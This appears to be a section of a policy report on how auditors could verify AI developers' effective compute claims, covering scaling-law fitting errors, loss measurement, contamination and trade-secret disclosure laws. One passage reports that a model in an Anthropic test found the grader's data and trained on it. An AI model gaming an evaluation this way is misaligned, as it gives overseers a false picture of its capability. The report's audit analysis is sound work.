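| Effective compute multiple | 5.3x | 15x | Over 100x |

The multiples differ so much partly because a loss of 1.93 is close to the irreducible loss on the refitted curves. But they all come from one set of experiments, and the last two differ only in how they treat five of the 245 runs, so an auditor needs the excluded runs as well as the fitted ones.

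Besiroglu and colleagues traced the poor fit of the published law to two mistakes. The first was that the paper rounded β to 0.28, while a comment in its public source file gave 0.2849. For 100 billion tokens, the rounded value makes the data penalty about 13 per cent too large. Rounding accounted for most of the visible misfit.

The second mistake was in the fitting program, where Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the prediction errors over all runs instead of adding them up. That shouldn't change which curve is best, but it made the result hundreds of times smaller. The program stops when further improvements look negligible, and with such small values it stopped before finding the best curve.

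The same fault made the law look far more certain than it was. Hoffmann and colleagues reported an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that describes how model size should grow with compute. Besiroglu and colleagues got an 80 per cent interval about fifty times as wide. They calculated that an interval as narrow as the published one would require about 600,000 training runs, but DeepMind had probably used fewer than 500. The program had again stopped early during bootstrapping, so each refit barely moved from its starting point and the results were almost identical.

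After the first version of the replication appeared, Sebastian Borgeaud, one of the original paper's lead authors, explained the averaging mistake on Twitter. Besiroglu and colleagues added his explanation to a revised version.

The original paper's main recommendation still stands. The refitted law implies about 20 tokens per parameter, rather than the faulty fit's 70 or so, which is in line with DeepMind's other two analyses and with how it trained its Chinchilla model. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found that the advice on splitting compute holds up when the analysis changes. But effective compute depends on the constants, which were wrong for two years in one of the field's most influential papers.

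Outsiders could find the mistakes because DeepMind had published a plot from which they could recover the data, two other analyses for comparison and a source file with more precise numbers. If the fit had stayed in a company's internal records, only someone inside the company or an auditor could have caught the mistakes.

### What the GPT-4 chart shows

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains a well-known chart comparing GPT-4's predicted and actual final loss. OpenAI fitted the same kind of curve as in the running example to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and used it to predict the final loss shortly after the training run started, without using any results from the run. The actual loss was very close to the curve.

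The chart gives compute as a fraction of GPT-4's, so GPT-4 is at 1. The loss is measured on code from OpenAI's internal codebase that the company had kept out of the training data. OpenAI didn't disclose GPT-4's size, training compute or training method, citing competition and safety.

If OpenAI's account is accurate, one carefully controlled recipe followed a smooth curve over four orders of magnitude. This is encouraging for effective compute claims, which depend on the same kind of extrapolation. A prediction made in advance is also much stronger evidence than a curve drawn afterward, but the reader has to trust OpenAI about when it made the prediction and whether earlier predictions had failed.

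Even without the compute figures, a reader could take the data points from the chart, refit the curve and calculate how many times GPT-4's compute the same recipe would need to reach a given lower loss. But to apply the result to a newer model, the reader would also need that model's loss on OpenAI's private code.

A reader also can't tell from the chart whether GPT-4's recipe was more efficient than an older one, because OpenAI trained the small models with the same method as GPT-4. And OpenAI describes the prediction only as highly accurate, without giving the error, which could be large enough to matter for a 4x threshold.

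Predicting performance on tasks was harder than predicting loss. OpenAI used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict how often GPT-4 would solve programming problems from the HumanEval test. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. Most of the predictions were good, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. On another task, larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones, and GPT-4 reversed the trend. An effective compute claim based on task scores therefore needs more evidence than one based on loss.

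The more recent Delphi project did publish what a reader would need. It trained a suite of open language models with 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP. According to Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the web page for one of the models, the team registered a forecast of the largest model's final loss in advance. The forecast used 300 times less compute than the run and came within 0.2 per cent of the result. In the running example, an error of 0.2 per cent near a loss of 1.93 corresponds to an error of about 12 per cent in compute, which would be small enough to tell 4x from 5.9x.

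The Delphi team has released the recipe, the model checkpoints, the data behind its charts and the code that rebuilds the training mixture from public sources. Outsiders can refit the curve with other methods, or retrain some of the smaller models. Delphi's largest run was tiny by the standards of leading developers, but the release shows that a developer can let outsiders check a forecast of this kind from start to finish.

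### Good fits that disagree

More than one curve can fit even Delphi's data. In *Ambiguous Fits* (October 2026), Mlodozeniec and Frei examined four sets of real runs, including Delphi's, Llama 3's and the reconstructed Chinchilla data. For each set, they fitted the five-constant Chinchilla formula with the standard method, then searched for other curves that matched the runs at least as well.

They extended the curves to 300 times the compute of the largest run. The compute needed to reach the same loss differed between curves by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set. By the usual standard, all of these curves were as good as the one the fitting program returned.

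Part of the disagreement comes from a poor search for the best fit. The standard program's fits were 2 to 180 per cent worse than the best possible fit, so a better search would rule out some of the alternatives. But in a test with invented data, two curves within 1 per cent of the best possible fit differed 75-fold in compute.

These ranges are the gap between the most extreme acceptable curves, and most would presumably agree more closely. Delphi's successful forecast shows that a well-chosen method can get the answer right, but other answers may also have fit the small runs.

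Mlodozeniec and Frei also offer a remedy, a program that divides the possible values of the constants into boxes and calculates the best fit each box could contain. It discards boxes that can't contain a curve nearly as good as the best found so far, and splits the others into smaller ones. It can then guarantee the highest and lowest predictions among all curves that fit nearly as well as the best. For a three-constant curve like the running example's, each of these limits took less than a minute to compute. For the five-constant formula, a guarantee at the required precision still took too much computation, so the 14-fold and 146-fold ranges come from an ordinary search and could be too narrow. They also don't account for noise, because each loss came from a single run.

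An auditor should ask for this kind of range in addition to a bootstrap interval, because the bootstrap shows how the result changes with the selection of runs but not how much the existing runs leave undetermined.

*(Mis)Fitting* (2025) surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling laws and found that many left out details needed to repeat the work. It offers a checklist but warns that no known set of steps guarantees a good fit. In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Xu, Elmatad and colleagues studied a popular method that trains models of several sizes with the same compute and fits a parabola to their losses. The method gave biased estimates of the best model size even on synthetic data without noise. For Llama 3, they estimate that the bias wasted about $1.4 million of compute, a small sum for a run of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

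These results suggest that a scaling law can be good enough for planning a model but too uncertain to support a claim about a threshold. A model slightly smaller than the best size performs almost as well, because the loss changes slowly around that size. An effective compute figure has no such tolerance for error, so it needs a much more precise curve.

### The cost of training the runs again

An auditor that doesn't trust the developer's records could train a new set of scaling runs with the reference recipe. Suppose it trains the same five sizes as before:

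0.01% + 0.03% + 0.1% + 0.3% + 1% ≈ 1.4% of C0

If the auditor tries five settings at each size, so that a badly tuned baseline doesn't distort the curve, the runs use about 7 per cent of C0, the reference model's training compute. For a reference model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, that is 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly more than the DeepSeek-V3 run. At the one-third utilization estimated for that run, the auditor would need around 3 million chip-hours, or about two months on 2,048 chips. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the auditor would pay about $6 million.

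The auditor could cut this compute by more than half by trying the five settings only at the four smaller sizes and predicting the best settings for the largest. The total would then be 3.2 per cent of C0, or 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. For a company that has just trained a model with 3 × C0, even the full set of runs would equal only 2.4 per cent of that model's training compute. Few independent groups could pay for the runs, and none could start them without the recipe and data.

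The largest new run uses 1 per cent of C0, so the auditor would still have to extend the curve 590-fold to reach 5.9 × C0. That is nearly twice the 300-fold distance at which Mlodozeniec and Frei found such large disagreements. In the running example, these five runs were consistent with any value from 2.6 to 27 × C0, so the auditor could not tell whether the model passed 4x.

A sixth run at 10 per cent of C0 would reduce the extrapolation to 59-fold, but that run, even with a single setting, would take more compute than the other five sizes with five settings each. Training the old recipe to 5.9 × C0 would take about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly 80 times as much as the five-size rerun.

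Combining the new runs with the developer's existing reference model takes less compute. If the new runs reproduce the developer's old losses and the curve through them correctly predicts the reference model's loss, the auditor has good reason to treat all six as one series. The remaining extrapolation is then 5.9-fold. The auditor would still need access, even if the small runs were fully independent, to confirm from the developer's records that the reference model used C0 and the same recipe, and to measure its loss directly.

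## Repeat the performance measurement

The auditor now has a curve for the old recipe, but also needs the new model's performance to read an effective compute figure off it. That figure depends on what the developer chose to measure. For example, which of two Anthropic models comes out ahead depends on the measure. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave the model 161.98 on its own index of general capability, slightly above the 160.73 of Claude Opus 5. But Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5 on CoBench, an internal test in which a model has to diagnose problems that Anthropic's engineers had already solved.

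With Opus 5 as the reference model, the effective compute of Mythos 5.1 would be above 1x on the index and below 1x on CoBench. Both gaps are small and could be noise, but even exact scores wouldn't show which test to use.

### Loss and benchmark scores

Heim and Koessler write that effective compute tracks risk only as well as the performance measure behind it. Loss is easy to measure and falls smoothly as compute grows, but it is weak evidence of whether a model can, for example, help someone build a weapon. They warn that effective compute based on loss may be no better a guide to real-world impact than raw compute, while making that weakness harder to see.

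Benchmarks can come closer to the risks a policy is meant to control, but their scores are harder to convert into compute. Scores can jump suddenly, and they flatten out near the top. Ho, Denain and colleagues describe this with an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (capability − difficulty)))

Here s is the steepness of the benchmark. On their average slope, a 4x increase in effective compute adds about 0.23 to a model's capability. If s is 4, that raises a score of 50 per cent to 72, but a score of 95 per cent only to 98. A few mistakes in the answer key could hide the smaller gain.

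Recent models score near the maximum on many tests. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that most benchmarks in its index were too easy for the model, which made the model's score more uncertain. By September the company had stopped running its automated AI research tasks on new models, because recent models had beaten the best human results on many of those tasks.

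Benchmark scores also depend on the prompt and on the scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. In an Anthropic task that involves making a piece of code run faster, Claude Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speed-up with the standard scaffold and 427-fold with an experimental one. A developer that wanted to stay below a threshold could choose the weaker setup. Loss is harder to manipulate this way, although the auditor still has to specify how much preceding text the model sees.

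Developers usually measure loss on the pretrained model and benchmark scores after post-training, so the two figures may describe different versions of a model. The same name can also refer to different versions. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend on an index of cybersecurity tests, but evaluators had used the name for both an early internal checkpoint and a much stronger version from April.

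### An error of 0.01 in the loss

In the running example, an error of 0.01 in the new model's loss, about half a per cent, would change 5.9x to 4.4x or 7.9x.

Part of the error comes from using a limited sample of text. If the losses on individual tokens have a standard deviation of 3, their average over 100,000 independent tokens has a standard error of about 0.01, and 10 million tokens would reduce it to about 0.001. Real tokens aren't independent, because a difficult document contains many difficult tokens, so the auditor would need more text. Scoring both models on the same text reduces the error in the difference between their losses, since passages that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other.

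Differences in measurement procedure can change the result, and scoring more text does not correct for them. One program might give the model 2,000 tokens of preceding text and another 8,000, or they might treat the start of a document differently. If such a difference raised only the new model's loss by 0.01, the result would fall to 4.4x. If it raised the losses of both the new model and the reference model by 0.01 and the auditor kept the old curve, the result would be 5.5x. The safest approach is for the auditor to score the new model, the reference model and the saved models from the scaling runs with the same program, and then refit the curve.

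### Models with different tokenizers

Loss is an average per token, so it can't be compared directly between models that cut text into tokens of different lengths. The usual solution is to convert it to bits per byte:

bits per byte = (tokens / bytes) × loss / ln 2

Suppose the old tokenizer averages 4 bytes per token on the evaluation set and the new one averages 4.4. The reference model has a loss of 2.00 per old token, and the new model has a loss of 2.123 per new token. In bits per byte, the reference model scores 0.721 and the new model 0.696, so the new model is better. Its score is equivalent to a loss of 1.93 per old token, which the old curve converts to an effective compute of 5.9 × C0. Applying the old curve directly to 2.123 would give only about 0.1 × C0.

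The error can also overstate effective compute. With a new tokenizer that averaged 3.9 bytes per token, a model that predicted the text no better than the reference model would have a loss of 1.95. Without the conversion, it would appear to have 3.4 times the reference model's effective compute.

Published figures also need enough decimal places. A developer that rounded 0.696 to 0.70 would leave readers with a range from 3.0x to 6.4x. A third decimal place would narrow the range to between 5.7x and 6.2x.

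Even bits per byte is not completely neutral between tokenizers. In *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) calculated it for untrained models that give every token the same probability. On English web text, a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens scored best. Two published tokenizers, each with 200,000 tokens, differed by 0.88 bits per byte in the same test.

That gap doesn't carry over directly to trained models, and bits per byte still correctly measures how well a model predicts a text. But changing the tokenizer can improve the figure without making the model more capable. Schaeffer and Koyejo examined 85 models with the same layers and training documents but different tokenizers. The correlation between bits per byte and scores on four benchmarks ranged from +0.02 to −0.30, where −1 would mean that lower bits per byte always went with higher scores. The scores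 differed only slightly more than they would between repeated runs, so noise probably explains part of the weak correlation.

They also propose an explanation based on multiple-choice tests. A model's loss on a correct answer includes the loss from predicting any of the listed options and the loss from choosing the right one among them. In 49 published models, a different tokenizer mostly changed the first part, which doesn't affect accuracy. An auditor could retrain one or two of the small scaling runs with the new tokenizer to see how much of the claimed gain comes from the tokenizer.

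### How the weights decide the result

A model rarely improves equally at everything. Suppose a new model shows 6x effective compute on code and 2x on general text, and a policy requires a full assessment at 4x. The developer has to combine the two figures and could reasonably do so in several ways.

It could take the ordinary average of the multiples, or average them on a logarithmic scale, which suits quantities that multiply. It could also average the losses and convert the result. For this last method, suppose both curves have an exponent of 0.15 and the reference model's reducible loss is 0.20 on code and 0.40 on general text.

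| Weight on code | Average of the multiples | Logarithmic average | Average of the losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.2x | 2.8x | 2.4x |
| 50% | 4.0x | 3.5x | 2.8x |
| 70% | 4.8x | 4.3x | 3.5x |
| 80% | 5.2x | 4.8x | 4.1x |

With equal weights, the model reaches the threshold under only one of the three methods. Averaging the losses gives the lowest figures because general text has more reducible loss and so counts for more than its assigned weight.

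In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic planned to use a weighted mix of datasets but did not publish the weights. In this example, even an outsider who knew both multiples exactly couldn't tell whether the rule required an assessment. An auditor should check that the developer fixed the weights and the method of averaging before it saw the results.

Real models can be just as uneven. R&D World's *How Opus 4.8 compares to Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5* reports that Mythos Preview scored 158.3 on Anthropic's index and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 155.5. On a test of fixing software problems that include screenshots and diagrams, Mythos Preview scored 59.0 and Opus 4.8 scored 38.4. A developer that gave such tasks a large weight would report a much bigger gap between the two models.

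### Test text in the training data

If some or all of the evaluation set was in a model's training data, which researchers call contamination, the model may have memorized it. Memorization lowers the loss without making the model better at predicting new text.

In the running example, suppose the new model has memorized 1 per cent of the evaluation set and has a loss of 0.30 on those tokens instead of 1.93. Its average loss falls to about 1.914, and its effective compute rises from 5.9x to 9.6x. A weaker model with a true multiple of 3x would appear to have 4.7x. If the reference model had memorized the text instead, the new model's measured multiple would be too low.

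In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect by contaminating models on purpose. They trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters on web text mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of the test questions and solutions from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. They fitted a scaling law for each number of copies.

Without contamination, the fitted irreducible loss on the test set was 3.594. Almost all the models had a lower loss than this after training on data that included one copy of the test set. By the effective compute formula, adding that copy reduced their loss more than infinite compute would have. The copy made up about 0.02 per cent of the largest model's training data.

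The "infinite" result should not be taken literally, because large models almost certainly achieve a loss below 3.594 on mathematics without having seen the test. That loss corresponds to a typical probability of less than 3 per cent on the right token. The fitted limit probably reflects the difficulty of extrapolating from five small models. But the drop in measured loss was real and would distort any multiple calculated from it.

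Loss was also much more sensitive to contamination than the share of problems solved. That share stayed near its starting level with ten copies or fewer and jumped at around 100. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the gains disappeared. A developer could therefore see normal benchmark scores and still have a loss measurement distorted by contamination.

The size of the effect in a leading model is unclear. In these experiments, larger models gained more from a given number of copies, but further training on fresh data weakened the effect. The effect might be small for a test that appears once among many trillions of tokens and large for a popular test that appears on hundreds of websites.

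To check for contamination, an auditor needs a searchable index of the training data as well as the test set. The search should cover reworded and translated copies, because an exact-match search would miss them. The auditor could then remove the affected passages and recalculate both models' losses. Without the index, the auditor could use text written after both models were trained. That text may still favor the newer model, which has more recent knowledge. The auditor would also have to score the saved scaling models on the new text to redraw the curve.

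Some forms of contamination don't show up in the training data. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview had to build a forecasting program. Anthropic excluded the attempts in which the model found the data that the grader would use and trained the program on it. Developers can also train on tasks that resemble a test without copying it. METR thought this was plausible for a contest to train a small language model on a limited budget, a task on which Mythos 5.1 did especially well.

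### Reasoning and other post-training

Reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model's answers without a matching fall in its pretraining loss. Ho, Denain and colleagues score OpenAI's small reasoning model o3-mini at 2.29 and the much larger GPT-4.5, which was not a reasoning model, at 2.09. On their average slope, this difference means o3-mini has 3.3 times the effective compute of GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 would very probably have done better on pretraining loss.

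Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the compute used for pretraining, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1 per cent. They wrote before reasoning models such as R1-Zero, which used far more compute after pretraining. They also cited estimates that improvements after pretraining could help a model as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute, so a measure that leaves out these improvements could miss most of a model's progress.

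Including post-training raises another problem, because the old recipe may have had no such stage. In the running example, suppose reinforcement learning raises the new model's benchmark score by as much as ten times more pretraining compute would have done. If the gains multiply, the auditor could defend any of these figures:

- 5.9x, by comparing the models before post-training.
- 59x, by comparing the new model after reinforcement learning with the reference model as the developer left it.
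- About 15x, by giving the reference model the same reinforcement learning, if that turned out to be worth only 4x to the older model.

The 59x figure probably best describes the change in risk for a safety threshold, because people will use the model in its final form. It is also the hardest figure to interpret. It implies that the old recipe would have matched the new model with 59 × C0 of pretraining, but there may be no scaling runs that connect pretraining compute to this kind of reasoning.

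The score also depends on how many tokens the model may use before it answers. Outside testers who gave Mythos Preview cybersecurity tasks found that its performance was still improving at their token limit. The auditor should therefore set several token limits in advance and report the score for each.

### Public and private capability indices

A combined index reduces the dependence on any one benchmark. Ho, Denain and colleagues built one by assigning each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a steepness. They then fitted these values by computer so that the resulting S-shaped curves matched the actual scores as closely as possible. Two models' capabilities can be compared even if the models share no benchmark, as long as results from other models link their benchmarks. To make these links reliable, the researchers left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks.

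The scale is arbitrary, so the method sets the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to zero and its steepness to one. The method also assumes that a single number can describe a model's capability, but Claude models did better than predicted on a coding test and worse on a test that involves images, while Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. The choice of benchmarks therefore implicitly determines how much each ability counts toward that number.

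Anthropic uses a private version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to judge its own rate of progress. The version introduced with Mythos Preview covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Only a few models and tests connect the public and internal data, and Anthropic warns that its scores aren't comparable with the public ones. It treats a model with and without reasoning as separate models and uses the highest-scoring version for the trend, so longer thinking can count as progress.

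Anthropic looks for acceleration by fitting one straight line to the earlier part of the trend and another to the later part, then dividing the second slope by the first. In April 2026 this gave a ratio between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where the first line ended. The company was most uncertain about which benchmarks to select. By September, with more models in the data, it concluded that Mythos Preview had probably been a one-time jump rather than the start of faster progress. Two months later METR estimated that the pace had roughly doubled.

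The index is also imprecise for individual models. The 95 per cent interval for Mythos 5.1 ran from 158.20 to 169.00, and the model was only 2.5 points ahead of Mythos 5. Some of this uncertainty affects both models equally, so the difference may be known more precisely than the separate scores. Anthropic also recalculates the whole index when it adds models, which slightly changes the old scores, so checking a past claim requires the exact version of the data behind it.

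Anthropic gave METR the scores of Mythos 5.1 and other models on 212 benchmarks, far more than the public received. Many of Anthropic's other measures of acceleration were redacted from the public report. METR said its work was not meant to verify whether Anthropic had complied with a particular threshold.

### What outsiders can measure

Outsiders can measure the loss of an open-weight model because anyone can download its parameters, run it on any text and read off the probability of every token. *Byte Language Models* (2026) does this with the public validation set for OLMo 3, an open model, and reports its results in bits per byte. The set contains 18,523 documents, including books, web pages, scientific papers and code. Another group could repeat the measurement exactly. But a developer that publishes a model's parameters may still keep the training data private, and then outsiders can't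 rule out that the training data included the test text.

Ordinary access to a closed product reveals much less. Users receive finished answers, and at most the probabilities of a few likely tokens, so they can't calculate the loss on a text of their choice. They also can't test the model as it was before post-training. They can run benchmarks, including new ones written after the model's release, and compare several products under the same conditions. The results show which model does better on those tasks. To convert the difference into a compute multiple, outsiders also need to know how steeply scores rise with compute, which they have to estimate from other models.

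If a developer publishes its evaluation set so that others can repeat the measurement, the test can easily end up in later training data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 corrects an earlier statement that the company trained only on the public training puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. The company had also used the public test puzzles. The reported scores were still meaningful because they came from a separate set that the benchmark's organizers had not made public, but the public test could no longer show how well the model handled new puzzles.

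Publishing the set would also achieve little for a closed model, because outsiders still couldn't measure the model's loss on it.

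## Deal with trade-secret limits on disclosure

An outside party would need the developer's training recipe, scaling runs and test data to repeat the checks described so far. Developers treat all of these as trade secrets, and American and European law mostly lets them. Several recent laws require developers to disclose some information about their models, but these laws focus on raw compute, risk assessments and general descriptions of data, and cover little of what is needed to check an effective compute claim.

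### What counts as a trade secret

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. California law and the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act both use a test of this kind, as PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) explains. The EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive uses nearly the same test. Protection requires no registration and lasts as long as the secret does, but it doesn't stop a rival from discovering the same method independently.

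The EU directive also covers information whose parts are well known if their precise combination is not. A training recipe fits this description. The 36 pretraining innovations in Barnett's catalogue are all public, but a company that combines some of them with its own data filters and learning-rate rules has a recipe nobody else knows.

Data mixtures and scaling runs qualify as trade secrets just as easily. Patel and Han's results give a developer good grounds to claim that its choice of data is very valuable. A rival with records of the developer's scaling runs, including the failed ones, would not have to pay to repeat them. Developers also have a technical reason to keep test data secret, since published test data can end up in later training sets.

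Hattingh (2026), in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, notes that companies can more easily claim trade secrecy for specific instructions that a competitor could follow than for abstract descriptions. By that standard, a developer could name its reference model, list the training stages it counted and give an error range without giving up a trade secret, since a statement such as "we counted pretraining only" wouldn't help a competitor train a better model.

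An old reference recipe is a borderline case. It loses commercial value as methods improve, and a developer might reasonably publish it after a few years. But companies often build new recipes from old ones, so a data filter from the old recipe may still be in use.

### What rivals could gain

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has made the case for secrecy in a lawsuit against California's AB 2013, a law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. In a motion quoted in Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*, the company argued that the law "hands competitors a roadmap" to how it develops and trains models. It later added that competitors could work out which data to gather for themselves from an incomplete list of its sources, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*.

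The running example gives an idea of what a recipe could be worth. To match the new model, a rival needs 5.9 × C0 with the old recipe but only 3 × C0 with the new one. If C0 is 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the difference is about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. At the utilization and rental price assumed earlier for the auditor's reruns, the new recipe would save the rival about $250 million on a single training run. The developer paid for the research behind that saving and might do less such research if rivals could copy the results immediately.

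Developers also have a safety argument for keeping training recipes secret. If a model that could help someone build a weapon takes 10^26 FLOP to train with the old recipe, a recipe twice as efficient would reduce that to 5 × 10^25 FLOP. More groups could then afford to train it, and they would stay under the 10^26 operations at which the state laws discussed below begin to apply.

Both arguments are strong for the recipe itself and weaker for the losses of an old model or the size of a past gain. Methods also spread when people change jobs. xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that it encouraged staff who moved there from xAI to take confidential information such as source code. A federal judge dismissed the suit for a second time in June 2026. She found that asking a new employee about past work doesn't amount to encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets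 Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). A developer can't count on the courts to keep its methods inside the company, so it has another reason to be careful about what it publishes.

### Dividing one published figure by another

A developer that keeps its recipe private can still reveal something through the headline number. Anyone who knows both the effective and the raw compute can divide them:

5.9 × C0 / (3 × C0) ≈ 2.0

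A rival that sees the efficiency multiplier learns how much the developer's methods improved, though not how. If the rival's own methods gained less over the same period, say 1.3x, it knows that larger gains were possible and may move money from chips to research. A series of such figures would also show competitors and investors whether the developer's progress was slowing.

By the same arithmetic, a developer that published its effective compute and its multiplier would reveal its raw compute, and so roughly what the training run cost. Anthropic illustrates a normal year with 3x compute and 3x efficiency, which multiply to 9x. If the company published real rates, a reader could easily separate the two factors.

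How much a rival learns depends on how precisely the developer states each figure, as the table shows for the running example.

| Effective compute, as published | Raw compute, as known to the rival | Multiplier the rival can infer |
|---|---|---|
| 5.9x | 3x, published | 2.0x |
| 5.9x | 3x, estimated to within a factor of two | 1.0x to 3.9x |
| Between 4x and 8x | Between 2x and 4x, published | 1x to 4x |
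| Above 4x | 3x, published | Above 1.3x |

Publishing ranges would often be a sensible compromise. From the figures in the third row, the public can tell that the model passed a 4x threshold, without the developer giving rivals more than a tiny amount of information about the recipe. This fails when the true figure is close to the threshold, because an honest range would include values on both sides of it.

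Competitors also learn less from the multiplier than it might seem, because without the reference recipe they can't tell whether 2.0x reflects excellent research or a badly tuned baseline. The same missing information prevents outsiders from checking the claim.

### Public and confidential disclosure

A trade secret ends when the public learns it, but it can survive disclosure to a regulator or an auditor if the recipient has a duty to keep it confidential. Developers' objections to publishing a recipe are therefore weaker against a private inspection. Hattingh, who is mostly skeptical of xAI's case, accepts that disclosure to regulators instead of the public might serve some of the public interest in training data.

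If a regulator examines the scaling runs confidentially and announces that the developer's figure is sound, outsiders still can't repeat the calculation. They have to trust the regulator's competence and independence as well as the developer's records.

### What the state laws require

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers of "frontier models". GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) defines these as broadly capable models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The law uses this count of raw compute to decide which developers have duties, but doesn't require them to publish it.

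Each developer must publish a short report with every new frontier model, with details such as the model's release date and intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and publish a framework that describes how they manage those risks. These required disclosures don't include a reference recipe, scaling runs or test data.

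Developers may redact these documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the redacted information for five years. The developer decides what to redact, and the clause doesn't require an official to approve the decision first.

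The record-keeping rule covers only information that a developer redacts from a document it publishes to comply with the law. If a developer wrote that effective compute had risen 5.9-fold and blacked out the number, it would have to keep the number. The developer could still delete the data from the scaling runs used to calculate that number, because the data was never in the document.

SB 53 could apply indirectly to effective compute claims. A large developer must follow its own framework and may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it has done so. If its framework required a full assessment at 4x, a knowingly false claim of "below 4x" would break the law. But the law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. The five small runs in our example were consistent with anything from 2.6 to 27 × C0, so a developer with similar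 records could defend a wide range of figures as reasonable.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) copies most of these provisions, including the 10^26 definition and the five-year rule. It adds a yearly independent audit for large developers from January 2028. The auditor checks whether the developer has met the law's requirements on frameworks and reports, and can see all materials reasonably necessary to do so, including unredacted versions of published documents.

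An Illinois auditor would have little reason to demand the scaling runs unless the developer's framework had an effective compute trigger. In that case the auditor could plausibly demand them, because it would need them to judge whether the developer had followed the framework. The developer may ban note-taking and copying and require the auditor to work on the developer's premises, so the auditor would have to do the whole calculation for refitting a scaling law on the developer's computers.

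The state may see less than the auditor, because the developer sends it a redacted copy of the audit report and may keep the permitted redactions even when officials ask for access. The Illinois General Assembly also exempted any unredacted reports and audit papers that officials hold from freedom-of-information requests. The developer must keep the full audit report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

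Hattingh notes that New York's RAISE Act, like SB 53, exempts trade secrets from disclosure. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as "substantially harmonized", though the Illinois law is distinctive in part for its independent audit. On that reading, New York gives outsiders no better access to recipes or scaling runs than California does.

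Employees are another source of evidence. SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees who report violations to the authorities, and federal law protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official to report a suspected violation of law. Erben and colleagues list whistleblower protection as a possible way to verify training runs. But the Illinois law counts only people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents as "covered employees", so an engineer who fits scaling curves might not qualify.

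### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act gives authorities considerably more. Under Article 53, providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, when the office asks for it. Annex XI lists the minimum contents:

- the architecture and the number of parameters
- the training methods, with the main design choices and the reasons for them
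- the type and origin of the training, testing and validation data, the number of data points, and the methods of selecting and cleaning them
- the computing resources used, for example in FLOP, and the training time

For models with systemic risk, the documentation must also describe the provider's evaluation methods and results. The public gets much less, mainly a summary of the content used for training.

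With a complete file, the AI Office could estimate the new model's raw compute by both of the usual methods. The file would also describe the recipe, but the description can satisfy Annex XI without including the exact code, settings and data an auditor would need to rerun it.

Documentation of the old recipe is harder to get. The documentation duty applies to each model on the EU market, so the provider must document the reference model separately only if it offered that model there. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, and many plausible reference models are that old. Annex XI also doesn't mention scaling runs.

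The Commission could ask for them under Article 91, which lets it request additional information needed to assess compliance. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself if the information it has is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. It can request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. The office could measure the model's loss on a text of its own choice if the interface returned the probability of each token.

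Article 78 limits these powers by requiring the authorities to protect trade secrets and to request only data that is strictly necessary for their tasks. Since the Act's threshold for presuming systemic risk is a raw count of 10^25 FLOP, a provider could argue that the Commission doesn't need data from scaling runs to apply it. The Commission would have a better argument for requesting that data if the provider had relied on an effective compute figure in its own risk assessment.

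The Commission has had these enforcement powers since August 2, 2026. The Act doesn't require it to announce a request for information, so outsiders may never learn whether it has asked a developer for scaling runs. Before then, even the Commission's advisers, Erben and colleagues, had to base much of their guidance on limited data and informal conversations with employees of AI companies.

| Law | What the public gets | What an authority or auditor can get | Does it reach the reference recipe, scaling runs or test data? |
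|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Framework and model reports, with redactions | Summaries of risk assessments for internal use | No; raw compute only decides which models count |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same, plus a redacted audit report | For the auditor, unredacted documents and other necessary materials | Only if the developer's framework depends on them |
| New York RAISE Act | Disclosures that exempt trade secrets | Broadly in line with the other two states | Probably not |
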